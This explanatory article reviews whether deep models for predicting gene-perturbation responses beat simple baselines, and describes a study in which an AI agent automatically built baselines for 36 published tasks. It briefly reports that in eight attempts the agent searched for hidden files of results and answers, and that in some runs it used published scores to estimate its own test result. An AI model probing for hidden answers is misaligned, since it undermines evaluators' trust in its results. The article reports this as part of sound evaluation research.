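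Suppose an experiment measures three genes, in the control, after perturbing A, after perturbing B, and after perturbing both:

| Measured gene | Control | A alone | B alone | Additive prediction | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

For gene 1, A adds 0.5 and B adds 0.3, so the prediction is 2.0 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.8. The error is the L2 distance between prediction and measurement, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. In this example it is √(0.4² + 0² + 0.6²) = 0.72, compared with 1.94 for the no-change rule. Gene 1 rose by less than the sum of the two effects, which biologists call buffering, and gene 3 fell by more than the sum, which they call synergy.

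The linear model approximates the table of training profiles, Y, as

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

where G has a row of 10 numbers for each measured gene, P has a row of 10 numbers for each perturbed gene, and b is the average profile. G comes from a principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of genes rising and falling together. Each perturbed gene is also a measured gene, so its row in P is a copy of its row in G. The model can therefore make a prediction for a gene that no training experiment perturbed. Fitting sets only the weights W, and a direct formula gives them.

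### Seven deep models

The study, published in *Nature Methods*, tested five single-cell foundation models. Developers pretrain these networks on the expression profiles of millions of cells, then fine-tune them for particular tasks. The scGPT and scFoundation papers said these models could predict the effects of perturbations. The other three, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE, were not built for this, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues added a linear step that turns their output into expression values. The study also tested two other networks, CPA and GEARS. GEARS uses a public catalogue of gene functions to relate genes that were not perturbed in its training data to genes that were.

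For pairs of genes, the study used data from Norman and colleagues, who raised the expression of 100 single genes and 124 pairs in K562 leukaemia cells. The researchers trained the networks on all the single perturbations and 62 of the pairs, then tested them on the other 62. They repeated this with five random splits and calculated the L2 distance between predicted and measured expression for the 1,000 most highly expressed genes.

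All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive rule. Other metrics and other selections of genes gave the same overall result.

A network might still be useful if it could predict where the additive rule fails. The full data contain 5,035 of these failures, called interactions, among 124,000 combinations of a pair of changed genes and a measured gene. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues counted a network as predicting an interaction if its prediction was far enough from the additive one. None of the networks found interactions better than the no-change rule did.

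The no-change rule can be scored on this test because its prediction is far from the additive one wherever the single effects are strong. In the example, it predicts 3.0 for gene 3, which is 1.2 above the additive prediction, and this counts as a hit because gene 3 does have an interaction. But the rule's prediction implies buffering, while the real interaction is synergy. The networks also mostly predicted buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and were even more rarely right when they did. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT hardly varied across perturbations.

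The second test was on single genes that were not perturbed in the training data. It used two datasets by Replogle and colleagues, from the cell lines K562 and RPE1, and a smaller K562 dataset by Adamson and colleagues. The study left out CPA, which was not designed for this task, and scFoundation, which needed genes that the data lacked. None of the other five networks consistently beat the average or the linear model.

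The researchers ran the networks with default settings where possible. A longer search over settings might have improved the networks' results, but the linear model also used one fixed setting throughout. The researchers limited fine-tuning to three days and asked the networks' developers to review the code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it gave worse results, so the researchers kept the original version. For UCE, they even used some measured values from the test data. The results come from only four datasets, chosen because the papers on GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had used them.

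Those papers had reported wins against weaker baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS on single-gene perturbations with CPA, the no-change rule and a method that passes effects along an inferred gene network. The scGPT evaluation did include a linear model, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues report that it seems to have predicted no change for any unseen perturbation. Predicting the average is harder to beat than predicting no change when most perturbations push cells in the same direction. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), a team at Pfizer, also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep models in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*.

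### The learned representations inside a linear model

A network can learn something useful about genes and still predict badly because the rest of it is poor. To test for this, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used the vectors that represent each gene in scGPT and scFoundation as G in the linear model, and GEARS's representation of perturbations as P. This reverses the usual substitution test by keeping the learned part and replacing everything around it.

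The linear model with these representations did as well as or better than scGPT and GEARS themselves. Linear models with representations from scGPT and scFoundation also beat the average, so the pretraining had captured some information about genes. But they did not consistently beat the linear model with summaries from the training data alone.

The version that consistently beat all the others took P from perturbation data in a different cell line, for example from RPE1 when predicting K562. This data helped prediction more than pretraining on millions of unperturbed cells.

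Pretrained models have also faced strong competition in cell typing, where a model names a cell's type from its measured profile and doesn't have to predict a response. *Simple models beat complex AI in cell typing* (Yesil, 2026) describes a benchmark in *Scientific Reports* with 1.3 million cells from six public collections. Logistic regression, a small trained classifier, scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives every cell type equal weight. On a breast cancer collection it reached 0.993, against 0.975 for a fine-tuned scGPT. The training and test cells came from the same collection, where labelled examples are plentiful, so the benchmark doesn't show how the methods compare when the test cells come from a different laboratory or tissue, and neither do the perturbation results.

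### How a shared shift favours the average

Different perturbations often change a cell in similar ways, for example by causing stress or slowing cell division. The change under a perturbation P is a shift shared by most perturbations plus an effect specific to P. The table shows changes from the control for four genes. The average predicts only the shared shift. The model predicts the shared shift plus P's specific effect, with an error of 0.6 up or down on each gene.

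| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared shift, which the average predicts | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Effect specific to P | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Measured change under P | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Model's prediction | 2.1 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −0.9 |

A common metric, Pearson delta, is the correlation between the predicted and measured changes from the control. It gives these scores:

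1. The shared shift makes up four-fifths of the measured change, counted in squares (4 out of 5).
2. The average contains all of this shift and nothing about P, and it scores 0.89.
3. The model contains P's specific effect as well, but its errors cost slightly more than the specific effect gains, and it scores 0.88.
4. Subtracting the average profile instead of the control removes the shared shift. The average's prediction becomes zero for every gene, so it has no correlation with the measurement, while the model scores 0.64.

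The average also has the smaller L2 distance, 1.0 against 1.2, for much the same reason that squared error favours blurred weather forecasts.

Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, measured the shared shift in ten real datasets as the cosine similarity between each perturbation's change and the average change. This is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.41 across datasets and reached 0.76 in Adamson's, where the experimenters had chosen genes from one biological process. The cell cycle is another source of the shared shift. In RPE1, 46 per cent of the perturbed cells were in G1, the growth phase before DNA copying, against 25 per cent of the control cells.

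The networks seemed to do better on datasets with a stronger shared shift. Across the ten datasets, the size of the shift correlated with Pearson delta at 0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS. On this metric, the average beat scGPT, GEARS and CPA on unseen single genes in every dataset.

Viñas Torné and colleagues then used the average of the perturbed profiles as the reference, as in step 4. All the scores fell to low values, with scGPT slightly ahead. They also checked whether each predicted profile was closer to the measured profile of its own perturbation than to those of other perturbations. The networks barely beat the average overall, but scGPT did clearly better on genes for core processes such as making proteins. It was also the only method that could partly tell which unseen perturbations damage chromosomes, with an AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance.

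The average scores about zero on the new reference by construction, so any model with a little correct information about individual genes will beat it. The networks' low scores therefore matter more than their lead over the average.

### The reply that the metrics were at fault

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (October 2025) defends deep learning more directly, arguing that the earlier verdicts against it stem mainly from the metrics. It tested 13 metrics on 14 datasets, using uninformative predictions such as the average as negative controls and an artificial prediction built to be about as good as the data allow as the positive control. In *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, Palla describes such positive controls as resampling cells that had the same perturbation, which in effect repeats the experiment.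 A metric that cannot score this repeat well above the average prediction cannot distinguish a good model from an uninformative one either.

By this test, mean squared error and Pearson delta with the control as the reference were often poorly calibrated. Rank-based metrics did better, as did metrics that give more weight to the genes that respond most to each perturbation. On the well-calibrated metrics, deep models beat the no-change rule, the average and the linear model. For pairs of genes, they beat the additive rule only in some cases.

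Viñas Torné and colleagues found that squared error was much less sensitive to the shared shift than Pearson delta, because it does not depend on the choice of reference. But most perturbations leave most genes nearly unchanged, so when squared error is computed over thousands of genes, noise can outweigh the effects that a good model gets right. Weighting deals with this problem, and *Diversity by Design* (2025) proposes also using it in training, to stop networks from drifting towards the average.

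Weighted metrics also have a weakness. In workshop slides from 2025, Huber, Anders and Ahlmann-Eltze of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) note that scoring only the genes with the largest changes leaves out all the negative examples. A model that predicts changes everywhere would lose little on such a metric, though it would be a poor guide for a biologist deciding which genes to follow up. Giving more weight to genes with large changes is a milder version of the same choice. The researchers also list drawbacks of the alternatives, such as noise when every gene counts, and suggest instead predicting outcomes of direct interest, such as how fast cells multiply.

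The reply shows that a model can contain real information that some metrics miss. It doesn't overturn the finding on pairs of gene changes, where the additive rule is the strongest simple baseline and deep models beat it only occasionally.

### Scores that rose without better biology

The Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest, tested these questions on new data. The non-profit Arc Institute measured 300 perturbations in about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells, released some as training data and kept others back. More than 300 teams made final entries in 2025. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the score combined three metrics:

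- The mean absolute error over all genes.
- The differential expression score, for finding the right set of genes that go up or down.
- The perturbation discrimination score, for how close each prediction is to its own perturbation's measured profile compared with the others.

Almost all the models had a larger mean absolute error than the baseline. The score did not penalise errors larger than the baseline's, so the best teams ignored this metric and worked on the other two. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, by the commentator gmdbioinformatics, criticises the metric because it covers about 18,000 genes, and the weakly or inconsistently expressed ones add noise but very little biological signal.

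Multiplying a model's predictions by a large number raises its discrimination score. The metric adds up the absolute differences between prediction and measurement. If the predicted changes p are much larger than the measured changes y, the difference for each gene is |p| − sign(p) × y. The sum of |p| is the same for every candidate perturbation, so the closest candidate is the one with the largest sum of sign(p) × y. The ranking then depends only on whether the model predicts the directions of change correctly.

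Scaling up a model's predictions can help match them to the right perturbation. Suppose a model predicts changes of 0.1 and −0.1 in two genes. The measured changes are 1 and −1 for the right perturbation, and 0 and 0 for another that does nothing. The absolute differences sum to 1.8 for the right perturbation and 0.2 for the other, so the prediction is closer to the wrong one. Multiplying the prediction by 100 makes the sums 18 and 20, so it is now closer to the right one. The scaling adds no information about the cell and makes the absolute error ten times as large.

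The contest's third-placed team used such scaling openly. Scaling alone was not enough to win, since a team also needed the right directions and a good differential expression score. But there were shortcuts to that score too. Chu's *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* describes using the number of cells per perturbation, which the organisers had supplied, to guess how many genes a perturbation affects. Perturbations that harm cells probably leave fewer of them, so a low count suggests a large effect.

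The winning team combined a pretrained network with statistics from the training data, such as how often each gene responds to any perturbation. The team found that purely AI-based methods did not consistently beat statistical baselines on two of the three metrics. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top...* (2025) describes how a regression method from 1970 led the leaderboard for a time and finished 15th. Deep learning did best in a separate prize for the highest average rank over seven metrics, which went to a generative network from the company Altos Labs. This result is better evidence than the main ranking because a wider set of metrics is harder to exploit.

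### Perturbation prediction in late 2026

For the second contest, Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) set a harder task and used six metrics. Teams had to predict the effect of lowering the expression of each of 300 genes in three cell lines for which they had only control data. They could use any other data. DeepTech深科技's Chinese news report on the results, *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), gives the top scores as 0.440 for the sequencing company Illumina, 0.335 for a pair of independent researchers and 0.326 for the drug company Xaira.

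The leading teams all started from measurements of the same perturbations in other cells and adjusted them to the new cell line. This approach had worked best inside the linear model in 2025. Public screens of two other cell lines already covered 298 of the 300 genes. Illumina credits its win to its own Billion Cell Atlas, a very large collection of perturbation data. Xaira had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but combined its output with measured perturbations and a statistical correction. The independent pair used only public data from 128 studies, which they had put on a common scale, and no pretrained foundation model.

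The contest's organisers found that the leading models predicted overly similar responses to the same perturbation across cell lines, and too many changes. The predicted responses had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured similarity was 0.55. The models captured what cells have in common but missed much of what is specific to each type. A real perturbation significantly changed about 22 to 44 genes in the validation data, whereas Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc Institute, said that the models did not yet add much beyond a direct measurement in another cell line.

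New papers now often include the simple baselines, and their results conflict:

| Study | Result |
|---|---|
| *The Delta Gap* (2026) | A simple linear baseline beats every deep variant on Replogle's data |
| *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) | A linear model with gene descriptions from a language model has a Pearson delta of 0.515, against 0.460 for the best deep network |
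| *PerturbDiff* (2026) | A deep generative model leads on two very large datasets and comes second on Replogle's |

Part of the disagreement may come from the data. *PerturbDiff* observes that a simple baseline can do well on one dataset and collapse on another. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen found that a majority vote, which always predicts a gene's most common response, was right in 62 to 80 per cent of cases on curated benchmarks but collapsed on the full, unfiltered data. The strength of a simple baseline therefore depends partly on which cases researchers select. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out".

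The strongest result for a learned model so far comes from *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 1 December 2026). The model, a language model from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania, was trained on more than 564 million cell profiles and then on measured perturbations in 235 cell lines. It predicts how a response differs from the average response, so training does not reward it for relearning the shared shift. Across 32 held-out settings, it recovered 49 per cent of the achievable signal on a measure of differential expression, compared with 33 per cent for predicting the average response and 31 per cent for the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage.

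This measure does not automatically give the average a score of zero, so the 16-point lead is a much better sign of learning than a win on the *Systema* reference. Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to search 15,000 compounds for ones that make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack. Laboratory tests confirmed that some of the compounds did, though the effect varied between cell lines. A search guided by the average response or by measurements in similar cells might also have found some of them, and running one for comparison would show how many of the successes needed the network.

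## Automatically built baselines for 36 published studies

Re-testing the gene-perturbation networks took people who knew the field, could get seven networks running and could think of good baselines. Few published models get that much attention. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model do part of this work by writing baselines for 36 studies from scientific journals. They cite three older re-tests, done by hand, among their reasons for expecting published baselines to be weak.

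### Three re-tests by hand

Recommender systems suggest films or products based on what people chose before. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) tried to reproduce 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences and succeeded with only seven. Six of the seven often lost to simple methods, such as recommending items similar to a person's earlier choices, when each simple method was tuned over 35 settings. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone beat one of the networks by a wide margin. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 networks. In 2020, the field's RecSys conference opened a track for reproducibility studies, which had published 51 papers by 2025. According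 to *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026), the track has made research more transparent, but its papers mostly rely on the same few datasets and evaluation methods.

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared neural networks with models such as gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It used 45 datasets with up to 10,000 training rows and tried about 400 settings per dataset. The trees led at every tuning budget, but they no longer lead on tables of this size. *Beyond IID* (2026) found that foundation models, which are networks pretrained to handle new tables, compete with or beat the trees on up to 100,000 rows. Trees and conventional neural networks still led on larger tables and on tests with unfamiliar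 groups, such as a new hospital. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs on its own newer model, ranks that model first overall on the same benchmark, but behind tuned conventional networks on large, grouped and time-ordered data.

Researchers had claimed large gains in long-range forecasting for Transformers, the type of network behind language models. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, noticed that the baselines predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction back in, so their errors accumulated, while the Transformers mostly predicted all the steps at once. They therefore built a linear model that also predicts all the steps at once, each as a weighted sum of past values. It beat five Transformers on nine datasets, in most cases by 20 to 50 per cent. Transformers have improved since, but *Superposition Is Not Necessary*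 (2026) notes that a linear model with at most 50,000 parameters matches PatchTST, a later Transformer. The newest forecasting networks are foundation models, and the best of them in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), TimesFM 3.0, had 30 to 49 per cent less error on short-range tasks than a forecast that repeats the last season, though that forecast is a trivial baseline.

### Choosing the 36 tasks

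Ellington and colleagues started with open-access articles published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals between January 2024 and September 2026. An automatic screen picked out abstracts that described a deep-learning method and sorted them by field. AI agents then read the full articles and listed the prediction tasks in each. The researchers checked that the papers and tasks were suitable.

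A written policy allowed one task per paper, preferably the one closest to the paper's main claim. It prohibited substituting an easier side task or choosing the measure on which the new method won by the most. If several measures were equally suitable, the first one in the paper's table was used. The baselines' results did not affect the selection.

The 36 tasks were the first complete set to cover eight scientific fields with at least three tasks each. They include predicting how well a compound dissolves, how strongly a drug binds to a protein, and how hard a finger presses based on recordings of nerve signals. Half of the tasks come from studies in *Nature Communications*, and only one each comes from *Science*, *Cell* and *Cell Systems*, so the results mostly concern studies published in the Nature family of journals.

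The comparison could include only studies with public data. Researchers who share their data may also be more careful about baselines, in which case the results would understate the problem in studies without public data. Outsiders can't test this, because they need the data to build a baseline.

### One script and thirty minutes

The language model was Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, which worked as an agent that could read and write files. Each attempt went like this:

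1. The agent receives the training rows with their answers, the test rows without answers, and a description of the task.
2. It writes one script, which has to hold back some training rows and report a score on them.
3. The script runs once, for at most 30 minutes, on four ordinary processors with no GPU.
4. It saves a prediction for every test row, and a separate program outside the agent's environment compares the predictions with the real answers.

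Ellington and colleagues repeated this five times per task, for a total of 180 attempts. The environment's only internet connection was the link to the language model. They kept the test answers and the files of published results and trivial predictions outside the environment. In eight attempts across all their experiments, the model looked for one of the files of results or predictions and found nothing.

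A test file can reveal the answers even when they are hidden. In a side experiment, Ellington and colleagues had to drop a task because the number of times a row appeared in the test file gave away its answer.

They also banned pretrained weights, because the earlier training may have included the test data. In forecasting, for example, *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) reports that only about 6 per cent of the 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 foundation models had never appeared in any model's training data. The ban makes the task harder for the baselines, since some of the published networks, such as the RNA model NucleicBERT, were pretrained.

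The instructions asked for "a reasonable baseline model" and did not require it to be simple. Any simplicity in the baselines comes from the time limit, the ordinary processors and the lack of pretrained weights.

### Simple baseline strength

The 36 tasks use different measures, some of which are better when higher and some when lower. To put them on one scale, Ellington and colleagues define

simple baseline strength = (baseline − trivial) / (deep model − trivial)

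where each term is a score on the test data. The deep model's score is the one in the original paper, and the trivial predictor is a constant or a fixed rule.

Suppose the measure is AUC, where guessing scores 0.50. If the baseline scores 0.88 and the deep model 0.90, the strength is 0.38 / 0.40 = 0.95, so the baseline achieves 95 per cent of the deep model's gain over guessing. A strength of 0 means the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and a strength above 1 means it beats the deep model.

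The formula also works for errors, where lower is better. If the error is 10 for the trivial predictor, 2 for the deep model and 3 for the baseline, the strength is (3 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.875.

### Results on the 36 tasks

For each task, Ellington and colleagues took the median over the attempts that produced a score. Across tasks, the median strength was 95.5 per cent and the mean 85.7 per cent. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the baseline matched or beat the published deep model.

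The mean is lower because the baselines did badly on a few tasks. Six had a strength below one half. Two of these were to predict molecular energies, and the others were to predict the energy with which molecules stick to a catalyst, the effect of mutations on gene activity, the location of proteins in the cell and the binding of DNA strands. In all six, the agent had to work from raw sequences, text descriptions of structures or atomic coordinates instead of ready-made columns of features. The type of input can't be the whole explanation, because the baselines came close to the deep model on some other tasks with the same kinds of input, such as predicting how an RNA molecule folds.

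Of the 180 attempts, 23 gave no score, 22 because of an ordinary bug in the script and one because of a missing library. All six weak tasks had at least one such failure. Counting every failure as zero lowers the mean strength to 79.6 per cent and leaves the median unchanged. The mean for a supervised agent would probably be higher, because a person could fix such bugs in a few minutes.

Repeated attempts at the same task mostly gave similar results. The best and worst strengths differed by 0.10 on a typical task, but by more than 0.2 on seven tasks, which is enough to turn a near-tie into a clear loss.

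The count of 12 is less reliable than the median. Ellington and colleagues compared each baseline with the published number instead of rerunning the deep model. In 13 cases the original study reported one number for several splits into training and test data, while the baseline ran on a single split. The published number can also overstate how well a model performs. For one task it was the best result from 488 versions of the model. Differences like these hardly affect a strength of 0.5, but they can easily move a task from 0.98 to 1.02 or back.

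### More computing time and less information

The setup affected the results on a second set of nine tasks, four of them also among the 36, which Ellington and colleagues chose for short running times and a mix of difficulty. With one script, the mean strength was 0.88 whether the time limit was 30 or 150 minutes. Taking the best of five attempts, judged on rows the agent had held back, gave 0.90. Letting the agent revise its script over ten rounds gave 0.92, and five hours of revision gave 0.96.

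None of these gains across nine tasks was statistically significant. The task descriptions for the agents with more rounds also included the deep model's published score, which Ellington and colleagues had removed for the single attempts. In two of the five-hour attempts, the agent used published scores to estimate its own result on the test data. More computing time probably helps on some tasks, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the extra information.

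They then took information away on the same nine tasks:

| What the agent received | Median strength |
|---|---|
| Full paper, all training rows | 0.88 |
| Abstract, all training rows | 0.83 |
| All training rows, no text from the paper | 0.82 |
| Abstract, half of the training rows | 0.80 |
| Abstract, a tenth of the training rows | 0.62 |
| Abstract and test rows, no training rows | 0.17 |
| Abstract only | 0.00 |
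| Column names only | 0.00 |

The agent needed the data far more than the paper. Claude Opus 5 may have seen the studies, or even their data, during its own training. If it had remembered the answers, it should have done well with the test rows and no training rows, and it mostly did not. The table can't rule out that it remembered which kind of model works on a well-known dataset.

One task shows how much a single instruction can matter. When Ellington and colleagues ran the finger-force task in the main study, the baseline had a strength of 1.01. In the information experiment, with the full paper and all the data, its strength was 0.15. The main study's task description asked for a separate model for each person and each direction of movement, and the later runs did not include that advice.

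### Did the baselines test the value of learning?

Nearly all the earlier cases included at least one non-learned baseline, such as a greedy rule, simulated annealing or a physics simulation. Here the only one is the trivial predictor. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a neural-network library. Both kinds of model are learned, and a small neural network written by an agent is not obviously a simple baseline.

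A strength of 0.95 therefore means that half an hour of standard machine learning gets 95 per cent of the way from a constant prediction to the published model's performance. The study tests how much the published model's novelty (its special architecture, pretraining or new training method) added, and provides little evidence about whether learning was worthwhile. If anything, most of the 36 tasks are good evidence for learning, because the baselines that did so well had learned from the data.

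That is a useful test, since the paper is usually about what is new. But it differs from replacing a network with random values or a fixed rule. On the finger-force task, for instance, we can't infer how well a formula from physiology would have done from the fact that an ordinary model ties with the published network.

The task description gave the score to beat in at least 23 of the 36 tasks, and the agent read the description in every attempt, but knowing the score was of limited use. The agent had one run, so it could not keep adjusting the script until it reached the target, and the score did not reveal the answer for any test row. An audit found no script in the main study that used the score. The advice in the descriptions probably helped the agent more, as the finger-force task suggests.

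### What a strength near one can hide

Strength measures improvement over the trivial predictor, so its meaning depends on how bad the trivial predictor is. The table shows the score a baseline would need for a strength of 0.95 on five of the tasks, calculated from the trivial and deep-model scores.

| Task and measure | Trivial | Deep model | Score at strength 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energies of carbon chains, error | 11.206 | 0.254 | 0.80 |
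| Energies of layered materials, error | 211.6 | 9.6 | 19.7 |
| Solubility, error | 1.102 | 0.950 | 0.958 |
| Protein phase separation, AUC | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.760 |
| Enzyme turnover, share of variance explained | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

On solubility, a baseline with a strength of 0.95 has an error less than 1 per cent larger than the deep model's, a difference hardly anyone would notice. On the carbon chains, a baseline of the same strength has more than three times the deep model's error, so the deep model could be usable for simulating a molecule when the baseline is useless. A constant is such a poor guess for energies that almost any reasonable model closes most of the gap between the constant and the deep model, and the differences that matter are all in the last few per cent.

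But when the deep model is barely better than a constant prediction, small changes in error move the strength a lot. On solubility, a change of 0.015 in the error moves the strength by 0.1. On enzyme turnover, the published model explains about a fifth of the variance, so neither it nor a baseline that matches it predicts well.

A baseline's strength also depends on the choice of trivial predictor. In one task, predicting gene expression after a chemical treatment, the trivial predictor has a correlation of 0.86 with the measurements, and the deep model has 0.97. A baseline with a correlation of 0.92 would have a strength of 0.52, but its strength would be 0.95 if the trivial predictor scored zero.

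Ellington and colleagues acknowledge that the strength depends on the trivial predictor and the measure, and that equal increases in strength may not be equally useful. For energies, it would be better to report the ratio of the two errors alongside the strength. The median of 95.5 per cent combines tasks where the remaining gap is negligible with tasks where it may be the whole point of the paper.

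### Baselines as part of peer review

Ellington and colleagues suggest that authors and reviewers could use automatically built baselines to check claims. They report that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received 19,525 submissions in 2026, up from 11,603 the year before, and reviewers seldom have time to write and tune a competing model. Five 30-minute attempts on four processors use very little computing power.

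An automatic baseline might also make reviews fairer to authors. *the myth of strong baseline* (2014), a blog post on language research, describes "does not compare against a strong enough baseline" as a complaint that can get any paper rejected. A baseline script and its score would make the objection much more specific, and authors could read the script, rerun it and point out mistakes.

Most of the work is in preparing the task, which means fixing the training and test rows, hiding the answers, writing the scoring program and checking for leaks like the repeated rows. AI agents did much of this for the 36 studies, starting from already published data. A journal could reasonably ask authors to submit data prepared this way for prediction tasks, but this would not work for medical records or company data. New manuscripts also have the advantage that the language model is unlikely to have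 seen them in training.

A reviewer should read high and low strengths differently. If a script that an agent wrote in a single attempt matches the new model on the same data, the paper needs to explain why. If the script does badly, the reason may be a strong new model or a poor script. On the finger-force task, a reviewer who had seen only the strength of 0.15 would have concluded that the published network was far ahead, but the baseline matched it after one line of advice. Low strengths would therefore need a second look from a person, and high ones would need a check that the script had not exploited a leak.

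Running several attempts and keeping the one with the best score on held-back training rows would reduce the number of poor scripts. In the main study, this rule would have raised the mean strength from 0.88 to 0.92 among the attempts that reported such a score. Choosing the attempt by its test score instead would inflate the baseline's score.

The same blog post asks whether a baseline has access to the same information as the new method. The baselines here did not when the new method used a pretrained network. Such a network's lead may come from the extra data instead of the design, and to tell which, a reviewer would need another baseline that also gets the pretrained features. The gene-perturbation study built one by putting the networks' gene representations into a linear model.

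A fixed toolkit is an alternative to writing a new baseline script for every paper. Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026), in *Can AI be Easy?*, offer fewer than 1,000 lines of Python as a baseline that heavier methods in software engineering should have to beat. On 20 of their benchmark tasks, simulated annealing with its 1983 default settings matched or beat more elaborate local searches. Everyone can read a fixed baseline, and every paper can be compared against the same one. But Menzies and colleagues limit their claims to tables of software-engineering data, while an agent can write baselines for fields as different as RNA and catalysts.

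Making a strength below 1 a condition of publication would be a mistake, because authors would soon look for datasets on which the agent does badly, and the score would lose its value as a check. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) describes a similar danger in forecasting, where improving the benchmark score can become the aim of the research. A model that only ties with boosted trees may also be useful in ways Ellington and colleagues did not try to measure, such as explaining a mechanism. Journals could instead publish the baseline's score next to the model's, in the original units, and let readers decide whether the difference matters for their purpose.
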